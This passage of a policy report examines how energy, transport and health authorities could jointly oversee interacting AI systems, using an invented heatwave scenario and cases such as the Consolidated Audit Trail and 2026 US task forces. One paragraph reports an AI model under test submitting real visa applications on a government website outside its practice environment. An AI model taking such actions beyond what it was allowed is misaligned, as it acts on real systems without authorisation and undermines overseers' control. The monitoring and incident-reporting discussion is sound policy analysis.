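The remaining entries are the current status of each system, officials' confidence in each fact, and the actions already under way. Samuel wants agencies to attach confidence levels and a documented origin to open-source intelligence, and the same practice suits operating data. Officials can use the origin to check whether two authorities are relying on the same source. They need the list of actions because fixing one problem can cause another. If the energy regulator gets a depot reconnected, the grid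 AI has to cut the same load somewhere else, and whoever oversees the customer affected should be told beforehand.

Here is how the sheet might look at 5.15 p.m. on the day of the heatwave. The figures are invented.

| System and operator | Authority | Affects | Latest log entry | Status | Confidence | Action under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-balancing AI, grid operator | Energy regulator | Bus depots and other flexible customers | 2.10 p.m.: cuts power to three depots | Normal; power due back at 7 p.m. | High: operator's own log | Regulator asking whether one depot can have power sooner |
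| Bus charging, bus company (no AI) | Transport authority | Road traffic | 4.30 p.m.: first buses fail to leave | 60 of 200 buses short of charge | Medium: one phone call, unchecked | Company moving charged buses to the busiest routes |
| Traffic AI, city | Transport authority | Ambulance routes | 4.50 p.m.: reroutes vehicles through side streets | Average journey time on target | High for the average; low for side streets, which have few sensors | None |
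| Ambulance-dispatch AI, ambulance service | Health authority | Patients | 5.10 p.m.: first crew arrives late | Crews six minutes behind estimates in two districts | High for the times; low for the cause | Dispatchers checking routes by hand |

No row is alarming by itself, but the "Affects" column shows how they are connected. It would have been just as useful three hours earlier, when only the first row had been filled in. An official who saw at 2.15 p.m. that the cut affected bus depots could have called the bus company to ask how long its buses' charge would last, though the table can't ensure that anyone makes that call.

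### Three ways to build it

The authorities could have every operator send its records to one database that all the authorities can search. They could instead leave the data where it is, so that the health authority's software can query the grid operator's software about whether a given site has power and receive only the answer. Estonia's public bodies have exchanged data in roughly this way since 2001, through X-Road. Or the authorities could rely on people, by placing liaison officers in each other's control rooms and sending short reports in a fixed format.

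| Method | What it needs in law | What it needs in technology | What it needs in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the data | Power to collect every kind of record and show it to every member, with rules on storage and misuse | Common formats and clocks; a large, secure database | Everyone trusts the body that holds everything |
| Query it in place | A gateway for each kind of question | An interface on every system, shared names for sites and customers, a record of who asked what | The holder trusts the asker, and the asker trusts answers that it cannot check |
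| Liaison officers and short reports | Permission to disclose the facts that a response needs | A telephone and a form | Officers who know each other, and employers who let them speak freely |

Pooling gives analysts the best chance of finding a link that nobody expected, because they can search without knowing the question in advance. Queries are weak at finding such links. The health authority would get a prompt answer if it asked about the depots, but it has no reason to ask. A liaison officer from the bus company might mention the depots unprompted, which a query interface will not do, but one person can follow only a few systems and cannot always be on duty.

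The technical needs of a shared picture are easy to underestimate. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025) drew on consultations with US emergency managers. It found that poor data management still hampered common operating pictures, even though these managers share a profession and much of their law. It also found gaps in communication, data sharing and resource allocation.

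It seems sensible for a new joint body to start with liaison officers and short reports, which could be working within weeks, and to pool only the register, the map and one line of current status for each system. It can later add queries for facts that officers repeatedly phone to ask about. Detailed logs can stay with the operators, provided the operators retain them and keep their clocks accurate.

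### Gateways, secrecy and commercial confidentiality

A regulator that obtains information under its legal powers can usually use it only for the purposes of the law that granted those powers. In Britain, for instance, the Utilities Act 2000 makes it an offence to disclose information about a particular business that the energy regulator obtained through its powers, except for purposes that the act lists. These exceptions, known as information gateways, typically specify who may receive the information and what they may do with it.

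Most gateways permit sharing but do not require it, so an official can decline. A cautious official will want legal advice first, which could easily use up the two or three hours that the authorities have in the heatwave. Regulations under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 go further and oblige emergency responders, including electricity distributors, to supply information that another responder reasonably requests, with exceptions for sensitive material. Onward sharing can also be a problem. If the energy regulator has a gateway to the transport authority, and the transport authority has one to the health authority, those gateways do not necessarily allow the depot data to pass from the energy regulator to the health authority.

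Personal data is often less of an obstacle than officials fear. European data protection law expressly allows processing necessary to protect someone's life, and the sheet above contains no patient names or addresses.

Security classification causes a different problem. Governments grade documents by the damage that disclosure would do, and the most sensitive line normally sets the grade for the whole document. If an intelligence agency adds one secret sentence about a possible attack on the grid to the main sheet, the whole sheet becomes secret, and the ambulance manager, who probably has no security clearance, can no longer read it. Intelligence agencies deal with this by writing a second version that leaves out sources and methods so that more people can read it. The safest rule for a joint body is to keep the main sheet at the lowest grade and put secret material in an annex.

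Companies also object to sharing, sometimes with good reason. The grid operator's contracts with flexible customers contain prices that rivals would like to see, and pricing data can help firms collude. But an authority that wants to keep ambulances moving needs the time and place of a power cut, not the contract prices. The objection is harder to resolve when officials want to predict which customer the grid AI will cut off next, because that depends on how the software ranks customers, which the supplier may regard as a trade secret.

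Incident reports work well when everyone gets a short notice and only a few people get the technical details, and the same split would work here. Two or three engineers under a confidentiality agreement could see the ranking. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts where participants wanted a similar division for models of catastrophic AI risk.

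### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The US Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is the most ambitious test of central data pooling by regulators. It grew largely out of the 2010 Flash Crash, after which investigators had to piece together order records from many exchanges and brokers. The CAT was meant to give them one record of every order, from its arrival at a broker to its execution or cancellation.

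The SEC adopted Rule 613, which ordered the consolidated audit trail, in July 2012. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to build the system under a joint plan, which the SEC approved in November 2016. A FINRA subsidiary replaced their first contractor in 2019. Brokers began reporting stock orders in June 2020, ten years after the 2010 flash crash, and the exchanges finished the last parts of the system in 2024.

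By then the CAT cost far more than planned. *The CAT's Ninth Life*, by the law firm Katten, puts the original estimate at $55.8 million a year and the later cost at more than $248 million. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding model that let exchanges pass their share on to brokers, but a federal appeals court threw it out in July 2025, mainly because the agency had not justified that provision. The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026 (*Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, 2026). It splits the CAT cost of each trade equally among the exchange or similar body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*.

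The privacy dispute is about the risk of keeping records on millions of investors in one place. The SEC dropped social security numbers from the design in 2020, and in 2025 it told brokers that they no longer had to report the names and addresses of individual customers. Critics want the remaining identifiers removed too. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that the American Securities Association found new support for its position in an investigation of leaked SEC case files. The leak did not involve the audit trail, but it bears on whether the SEC can be trusted with sensitive records.

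In April 2026 the SEC opened a review of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) that even asked whether to "eliminate the CAT in favor of developing a different audit trail". Katten attributes that question partly to the industry's frustration over cost and governance. On 20 November the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and take over the system from 29 exchanges and associations. Congress would fund it, and comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The brokers' association SIFMA, which had called for direct SEC control, supports the plan, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

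The CAT does give investigators a very large set of time-aligned records, with brokers' clocks for electronic orders within 50 milliseconds of the national standard. Two of its limits matter more for joint oversight than its cost. Firms have until 8 a.m. the next day to report, so authorities can use the database to explain a crash afterward but not to respond while it is happening. It also covers shares and options but still leaves out futures, the market the CFTC oversees, sixteen years after the 2010 fall began there.

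A city's AI systems produce far less data than the US stock market, so pooling their logs need not take a decade. Many of the problems with the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) came from its governance, because the organisations that had to build the database disagreed with those that had to help pay for it. Authorities planning to pool AI logs would do well to settle ownership and funding before they choose a contractor.

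### Why the same display can mean different things

Even if the authorities solve all of these problems and every official has the same sheet, officials may still understand it differently, Jeroen Wolbers and Kees Boersma (2013) argue in *The Common Operational Picture as Collective Sensemaking*. They observed how emergency professionals handled information during disaster exercises in the Netherlands, and found that people from different services attached different meanings to the same information.

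Wolbers and Boersma blame the common "information warehouse" view, which assumes that facts have one fixed meaning, so the task is to collect, sort and distribute them. They prefer the idea of a "trading zone", a term from the history of science for a place where groups with different vocabularies develop enough shared language to work together. Officials in a trading zone discuss what a fact means for each service and what each will do about it.

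The heatwave sheet, for example, lists the grid AI's status as "normal". To the energy regulator, this means that load is below the limit and no protected customer has lost power. A health official could easily take it to mean, wrongly, that the electricity supply is not a cause of tonight's trouble. It would help if the energy official added, "Normal for us, but three bus depots are off until seven. Does that matter to anyone?" A better display would not help much, because the word "normal" is accurate.

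Discussing information takes longer than posting it to a shared database. If the authorities have only two hours, spending half an hour discussing every entry would be a poor use of their time. The evidence for discussion also comes from close observation of exercises, which can reveal misunderstandings but not how often they change the outcome of a real emergency. A reasonable compromise is to distribute facts at once and hold a short call at fixed intervals, in which each official says what has changed and what it means for their own service.

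### JESIP and the Manchester Arena attack

British emergency services have tried to turn this kind of exchange into routine. The Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Programme (JESIP) began in 2012, after a series of inquests and reviews had criticised how police, fire and ambulance services worked together. Its joint doctrine tells commanders to meet in one place, communicate in plain language, coordinate, assess risks jointly and establish shared situational awareness. The first person on the scene sends a METHANE report, named after the initials of its seven headings:

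- Major incident: whether anyone has declared one
- Exact location
- Type of incident
- Hazards, present or suspected
- Access, including safe routes and a meeting point
- Number and condition of casualties
- Emergency services present and still needed

The format is short enough to send by radio in about a minute, and a listener can easily notice a missing heading. The headings would have to change for connected AI systems. "Access" might instead cover upstream and downstream systems, and officials would also want to know whether anyone has already stopped or altered the system.

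The doctrine was four years old when a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017. The public inquiry under Sir John Saunders reported on the emergency response in November 2022 and found that joint working had failed when it mattered most. The bomb went off at 10.31 p.m. Sixteen minutes later the duty officer of Greater Manchester Police declared Operation Plato, the code for a suspected marauding terrorist attack with firearms, but did not tell the fire and ambulance services. A fire officer tried to telephone him and could not get through. Fearing a gunman, the fire service gathered its crews at a station about three miles away, and they reached the arena more than two hours after the explosion.

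The services did not agree on a single meeting point, and only three paramedics entered the foyer where the bomb had exploded while casualties were still there. The inquiry concluded that one of the victims, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the emergency response had been adequate.

The services had a doctrine, radios and every legal right to talk, so an information gateway or database would not have fixed this. They lacked a duty officer with time to tell anyone, because too many tasks fell to one person. The code word alone might not have been enough. Operation Plato brings in armed police and can keep unarmed staff out, so the fire service also needed to hear that police in the foyer had not found a gunman. In a joint body for AI, one person's only job should be to inform the other authorities, with a deputy to answer a second phone line. A bombing at one site is very different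 from a slow failure across a city, but the heatwave is, if anything, the harder case, because no sudden event alerts the authorities.

### Oversight of whole populations of AI agents

Proposals made specifically for AI tend to start from the data. The most detailed is in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department. The report sorts deployments of AI agents into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, called federated, several organisations run their own agents under agreed rules, as in an online marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet and no authority governs them all.

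Reid and colleagues identify a "population-scale monitoring gap" from the second tier upwards: an organisation can see everything its own agents do and still miss the wider pattern they belong to. For example, many households might use shopping agents to choose an energy supplier. If one supplier cuts its price slightly, thousands of agents switch to it at once, the supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all move to the next supplier. Each agent has worked as intended, and only someone looking at all of them together would see the market swinging back and forth.

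Under the proposed remedy, members of the shared framework must report incidents to one another, and a common monitoring system combines their data into measures of the whole population of agents, such as how many switch supplier at the same moment. When a measure passes a set level, circuit breakers slow or pause the agents.

Reid and colleagues suggest a way to reconstruct events afterwards while leaving data where it is. Each organisation keeps and cryptographically signs the log of its own agents, and a shared system of identities lets investigators link the logs. Signing stops an organisation from later denying an entry or quietly rewriting it, though it does not prove that the entry is true. The scheme mostly fails on the open internet, because no platform sits between the agents to monitor them and nobody can compel them to carry an identity.

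The framework addresses organisations that deploy language-model agents, so public authorities that use it are extending its scope. The heatwave operators have no shared agreement, but their authorities could create one by requiring log-keeping and data sharing in each licence. Choosing what to measure is harder. Nobody would have set up an indicator linking bus depots to ambulances. A general indicator that counts how many public services in a district depart from their usual pattern at the same time might have caught the problem by five o'clock. But it would probably also go off on most hot days, and officials would learn to ignore it.

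### An information-sharing centre for AI

The other main proposal is an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, through which companies would share information with one another and the government. ISACs in sectors such as water and finance let organisations exchange warnings about threats. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026, a CISA official told reporters that it was still "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In September, Jackson and colleagues were still describing the need for one.

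Participants in the workshop wanted a trusted third party, outside both government and industry, to hold the information. Their model was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines and crews were reluctant to report directly to the regulator. They also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a risk before anyone has fixed it. IT-ISAC, the existing IT industry centre, would rather use existing centres than create a new body (*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*). It has a point, since an attack on a hospital's AI system concerns the hospital sector as much as the AI sector, and a separate centre adds one more place to check.

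Meanwhile, the number of other bodies has grown. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, without specifying which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In August an industry group that includes Nvidia announced a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). A presidential task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure operators followed in October. A month later, CISA, which has the closest ties to those operators, was missing from public discussion of the task force, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026). Each body may be useful,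 but a company with a warning now has to work out which one to contact.

Legal protection for companies that share information is also weak. A 2015 US law protects those that share cyber threat information, but Congress has kept it in force through short extensions (FDD, 2026), and in mid-November it was again close to expiring (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). Lawyers can hardly advise companies to share openly when the protection may lapse within weeks. A new federal council for infrastructure operators lacks the liability protection that its predecessor offered (Health-ISAC, *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*).

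Even with firm legal protection, an AI centre on this model would help little in the heatwave, because its members would share information about attacks and vulnerabilities, and the heatwave involves neither.

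## Who sits on a joint body, who leads it and who decides

Suppose that at 5.15 p.m. on the day of the heatwave, officials from the energy, transport and health authorities are looking at the shared sheet, and two of the three want one bus depot to get its power back early. The health authority wants this most, but the law gives it no say over electricity. The energy regulator might be able to require it, but would risk missing its own target to help meet another authority's. If nobody has the authority to decide, the depot has no power until seven.

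### Four designs

Governments have set up at least four kinds of joint body: standing councils, forums of regulators, groups under lead agencies, and crisis networks. A lead agency is the authority named to direct or coordinate a joint response. Of the five examples in the table, only the EU AI Board deals specifically with AI.

| Design and example | Members | Who leads | How it decides | Legal powers of its own | Staff |
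|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing council: US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) | Ten voting members: nine heads of federal bodies and an insurance expert; five non-voting | Treasury Secretary | Majority for most matters; two-thirds, including the chair, for its strongest power | Can put a financial company under Federal Reserve supervision; otherwise recommends | Secretariat in the Treasury, plus a research office |
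| Standing council: EU AI Board | One representative from each of the 27 member states | One of the representatives | Its own rules of procedure, which it adopts by two-thirds | None; it advises | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Forum of regulators: UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) | Regulators for competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct | Chair rotates among the four | Agreement | None | Small team that the members fund |
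| Group under lead agencies: US Cyber Unified Coordination Group | The FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office, plus others the incident concerns | Each lead agency for its own line of work | Agreement; unresolved disputes go up to a White House group | None; members use theirs | Officials lent by the members |
| Crisis network: EU-CyCLONe | Cyber crisis authorities of the 27 member states; the Commission in serious cases | The country holding the EU Council presidency | Agreement | None; it prepares decisions for political leaders | ENISA, the EU cyber security agency |

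FSOC is the only one of the five bodies that can bind anyone outside it. Congress created it in 2010, after a financial crisis in which no regulator had been responsible for the system as a whole. The council can place a large nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. The company normally gets notice and a hearing first, but two-thirds of the members, including the chair, can vote to skip that step if the threat is urgent. FSOC has placed four companies under this supervision. It reviewed the last of them, MetLife, for well over a year before deciding, but MetLife sued and a court overturned the decision in 2016. By late 2018 the council had released the other three.

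A weaker FSOC power may be a better model for AI. The council can recommend stricter standards to a regulator, which then has 90 days to adopt them or explain in writing why it will not. A coordination cell could use the same rule with a much shorter deadline. If the health authority asked for power at the depot, the energy regulator would have to agree or explain its refusal within, say, twenty minutes. The regulator would keep its mandate but could no longer refuse a request by ignoring it.

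The EU AI Board brings member states together, but responding to the heatwave requires different sectors to work together. Each state's representative is supposed to help coordinate the authorities at home, though the Board itself would have little role in a problem inside one city. It could be useful if the same dispatch software went wrong in several countries.

The DRCF is closer to what the heatwave authorities lack, because its members are regulators with different mandates in one country. Three of them set it up in 2020 without a new law, and the financial regulator joined the following year. In a pilot that began in 2024, businesses could get one joint, informal answer to a question that fell under at least two of the regulators. A forum like this costs little to run, and its staff get to know one another before anything goes wrong. But no member has to follow the others, and the forum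 has no emergency role because it was designed for policy work.

The other two designs are for emergencies. A 2016 presidential directive on cyber incidents divides the US response into lines of work and names a lead for each. The Justice Department, through the FBI, pursues the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps victims repair their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence, and any federal agency under attack keeps its own services running. EU-CyCLONe connects the technical teams that handle an attack with the ministers who make political decisions about it. Its chair rotates every six months with the Council presidency, which gives more countries experience of the role, but the chair can change in the middle of a crisis.

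### Unified command

Under the US directive, forming a coordination group does not change any agency's authority. This follows unified command, in which each authority keeps its powers but uses them under one shared plan. Fire agencies in California developed the system behind it in the 1970s, after crews from different departments struggled to work together on large wildfires. US emergency services now use it for most kinds of disaster.

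Each authority with legal responsibility for part of the incident sends one commander, and the commanders work from the same place. They agree on a single list of objectives and write it into a plan for a fixed period, often 12 or 24 hours. One operations chief carries out the plan. Each commander still gives orders only to their own organisation and answers only to it.

In the heatwave, the period would have to be closer to an hour, and the plan could fit on half a page. The shared objective might be to get ambulances to patients on time without overloading the grid. The energy official would ask the grid operator to restore power to one depot by 5.45 p.m. and cut a shopping centre's cooling instead. The transport official would have the city stop sending through traffic down side streets in the two worst districts. The health official would have dispatchers add several minutes to the software's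 estimates there until the streets cleared. None of the three officials would need new powers, provided each could already require its own part of the plan.

That proviso matters because a regulator oversees companies but does not command them as a fire chief commands fire crews. The energy regulator does not operate the grid, and it may have to give the operator notice and a chance to respond before ordering a change. Without a pre-agreed power for such cases, an official might only be able to ask for the change.

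Unified command has no general rule for resolving deadlock. The commanders are supposed to reach agreement, and the doctrine doesn't provide for a vote. Some US laws settle who decides for particular hazards. In a large oil spill, for example, a federal on-scene coordinator works alongside the state and the company responsible, but directs the response if they disagree. A joint body for AI would need a similar rule for who decides when its members disagree.

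### The coordination groups for SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange

The US used the lead-agency design twice within a few months, forming a coordination group for each of two cyberattacks. In 2020, attackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management program. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and the attackers spied on a much smaller number, including several federal agencies. In March 2021, Microsoft disclosed that attackers were exploiting flaws in its Exchange email servers, and the US later blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security. CISA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence belonged to both groups, with support from the NSA. The Exchange group also included private companies.

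The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed both groups in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). The agencies involved told the GAO that a central forum had improved coordination among them and with companies, and that working with the private sector had made the response more efficient. But sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult. Agencies had also kept different amounts of data about their network activity, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

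The agencies themselves supplied these lessons, so their praise for the forum deserves some caution, and nobody can know how they would have done without it. Their complaint about slow sharing is more convincing, since officials had little reason to invent it. It is also discouraging for AI oversight, because these agencies already worked together on cyber security, had staff with clearances and had a directive setting out who led on what, while energy, transport and health authorities would start with less.

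CISA took the most forceful action in the SolarWinds case under its own authority, without needing the coordination group. On 13 December 2020, it ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products by noon the next day. The members announced the group three days later. CISA could act quickly because the law already allowed it to issue emergency directives to those agencies. It could not issue such orders to the thousands of private companies that used Orion, and joining a group with the FBI did not change that. In the Exchange case, the FBI also relied on its own mandate when it got a court's permission to remove attackers' software from hundreds of private computers.

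### The US bodies of 2026

The United States created two joint bodies for AI in 2026, and both depend heavily on cooperation. The first is the AI and cybersecurity coordination group that the White House announced in July, which appears to be the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. In the June executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump directed the Treasury to form the clearinghouse in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The Treasury was to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA.

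Its members are supposed to avoid searching the same software twice, check which flaws are real and agree on which patches should go out first. They include developers of open-source models, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), though the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, did not name them. The order gives the group no power over its members, so a company can keep a flaw to itself and a water utility can leave one unpatched.

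The second body, the presidential task force, is more senior and has a wider remit. Trump announced it on 4 October as the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

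The task force is temporary. According to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), it formally adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window. That window closes on 12 February 2027. Much of the work is study. The President's science advisers are to assess risks to infrastructure, risks from biology and dual-use technology, and the control of models. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) described the task force's main assignment as a report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

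It also has three committees. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Reuters' account gives no rule for resolving disagreements between the leaders. None of the four runs an energy, transport or health authority, so the officials who would matter most in the heatwave would have to join as guests.

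The task force's first case involved an Anthropic model. While testing it on a practice copy of a US government form, the company found that the model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department on 8 October and also informed the task force, so a coordinating body learned of the incident much sooner after disclosure than in the Medicare case. The task force responded that AI companies must report and remedy such incidents. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

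The task force then put Michael in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but that the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that at the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

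Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, so any penalty has to come from an agency with a mandate, under an existing law. The FTC can pursue a company that deceives consumers, and prosecutors can charge someone who breaks into a computer, but reporting an incident three weeks late may not fall under either power. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes the task force as urging other agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, a decision it apparently cannot make for them.

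The companies' own promises are also voluntary, although Trump has called the September accord behind them "morally binding". The six signatories have agreed to form safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards and aim to hold a review by an independent board committee. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

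| Matter | Position in early December 2026 | Who could compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI incidents to the federal government | The task force calls it an obligation; no stated penalty | Nobody in general; particular state or sector laws may apply |
| Safety teams, auditors and controls at the six companies | Voluntary, with dates | Nobody, unless a company misleads the public about them |
| Sharing vulnerabilities through the July group | Voluntary | Nobody through the group |
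| Giving the government early access to the most capable models, for up to 30 days | Voluntary under the June order | Nobody; the order rules out using that section to create compulsory licensing |
| Securing civilian federal computer systems | Binding | CISA, through directives to those agencies |
| Fraud, deception and computer crime | Binding under existing law | FTC and Justice Department |

Voluntary arrangements can achieve a lot when companies want to stay on good terms with the President, and officials can set them up much faster than Congress can pass a law. But if a developer refuses a lead official's request to suspend an agent, the official can only call an agency that might have grounds to act.

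The task force may also make it less clear who leads in an emergency. If a developer's AI agent broke into a power company, the FBI and CISA would lead under the 2016 directive, with support from the intelligence director's office. Under the task force, the intelligence director chairs and a Pentagon official runs reporting and response. Someone should decide beforehand which arrangement applies, because a company under attack can't be expected to work it out.

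The task force may also hand some of the work to industry. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects Clayton to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation for safety specifications and incident response. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen argues that nobody will trust the companies if they alone define safety. He contrasts them with FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, which has thousands of members and an independent board. He wants hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups to join the new organisation. Including organisations that deploy AI would help, since they see effects that developers miss, but a self-regulator would still have no power over the depots.

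Other countries have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August. Most were relatively strong on institutions and weaker on evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Because the assessment relies on public information, it may miss working arrangements that are not publicised and give credit to some that are not followed in practice.

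### The arithmetic of decision rules

The choice of decision rule can matter more than the choice of members. Suppose a joint body with eight members has to make a decision within an hour, and each member independently has a 0.9 probability of being reached and agreeing in that time.

If all eight members have to agree and each is available and willing 90% of the time, the chance of a decision is 0.9^8, or 43%, so the group would fail to decide more than half the time. For a 90% chance of unanimity, each member would have to be available and willing 98.7% of the time. With 27 members at 90%, as in an EU body with one vote per country, the chance of unanimity falls to 6%.

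A vote that needs five of eight members fails only if four or more are missing or opposed. There are 70 ways to choose four members, so the chance that exactly four are missing or opposed is 70 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.46%. Adding the chances for five to eight members brings the total to 0.5%, so the vote succeeds 99.5% of the time. A single lead who can decide alone succeeds 90% of the time, which is the chance of reaching one willing person. A deputy with the same authority raises this to 99%.

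These figures assume that members are independent, which is rarely true in an emergency. The same power cut can disable everyone's phones, and the same unclear clause can delay all eight lawyers. Suppose such a shared problem stops everyone in 5% of emergencies, and members are independent in the rest. If each member's overall chance stays at 0.9, the results change as follows.

| Rule for eight members | Independent members | With a 5% chance of a shared failure |
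|---|---|---|
| All eight agree | 43% | 62% |
| Six of eight, including the chair | 88% | 90% |
| Single lead | 90% | 90% |
| Six of eight | 96% | 94% |
| Lead or deputy | 99% | 95% |
| Five of eight | 99.5% | 95% |

Unanimity does better because members now tend to fail at the same time, leaving more occasions when nobody fails. The majority rule fails about ten times as often as in the first calculation. If all eight members always succeed or fail together, every rule in the table gives 90%. A joint body that relies on majority voting should therefore try to remove shared causes of failure, for example by giving members a second means of communication and settling the legal questions in advance.

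Members also differ in how likely they are to agree. The energy regulator in the heatwave bears the cost of reconnecting the depot, so suppose it agrees only half the time, while the other seven members each still agree with probability 0.9. A vote that needs five of the eight members still passes 98.6% of the time. But if only the energy regulator can order the reconnection, and the vote does not bind it, the depot gets its electricity back in at most half of cases. Majority voting speeds up a joint response only when the law makes the result binding on the member whose authority the group needs.

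Some bodies deal with absent members through a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. If half of each member's 10% chance of not approving comes from being out of reach and half from refusing, the procedure raises the chance of unanimous approval from 43% to 66%. The danger is that it can bind members to proposals they haven't read. In the Medicare case, it would have committed Services Australia to whatever OpenAI's unread email proposed.

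This arithmetic doesn't measure whether the decision is good. A lead who acts alone may not know that reconnecting the depot would overload a local cable, while a slower rule gives the person who does know a chance to speak. Different rules therefore make sense for different decisions. The lead could decide alone on easily reversed steps, such as calling a meeting, requesting data or issuing a joint warning. The authority with the mandate could still issue orders to a grid or traffic operator, subject to the short deadline for agreeing or explaining. The lead needs a deputy for all of this, and most of the benefit would be lost if the deputy were absent.

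### One regulator, joint bodies or deliberate overlap

All these rules assume separate authorities. A government could instead create a single AI regulator, and the case for doing so is strongest when harm comes from interactions between systems. One regulator with authority over the grid, traffic and dispatch systems could weigh late ambulances against the load on the network without needing another authority's permission. It would need no information gateway between its own departments. It could also bring scarce experts together, whereas three authorities might each struggle to hire one good AI engineer when companies would pay more.

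Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) found, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, that central international institutions have more political power and avoid duplicated effort. Their best example of what goes wrong without one, which resembles the heatwave, is the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone but are potent greenhouse gases. Each set of rules made sense for its own problem, and governments took decades to amend the treaty.

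However, Cihon and colleagues also found that central institutions are slow to set up and brittle afterwards, because companies have only one body to lobby and there is no fallback if it fails. World trade talks show how negotiation can slow as more parties join. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months with 125 parties. A national legislature can move faster, so the comparison only partly applies within one country.

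A more basic difficulty is that the depot problem is mostly about electricity and buses, so an AI regulator would still need the energy regulator to say which customers can safely lose power. The UK had a similar experience in finance when it merged most financial supervision into the Financial Services Authority, which still had to work with the Bank of England and the Treasury in a crisis. The three had a written agreement on their roles when customers queued to withdraw their money from the bank Northern Rock in September 2007, but a parliamentary committee later criticised their lack of a clear leader. In 2013 the government split the authority in two.

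In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi make the best-known case for keeping agencies' separate mandates and coordinating them. They argue that legislatures often give several agencies related or overlapping powers, and that merging agencies is politically difficult and tends to move the boundaries between them rather than remove them. Coordination can keep each agency's expertise while reducing gaps and contradictions. The tools they describe range from duties to consult and written agreements to joint rules. In 2010, for example, the US environmental and road safety agencies issued joint standards for cars. One agency regulated greenhouse gases and the other fuel economy, and carmakers could meet both standards with the same fleet.

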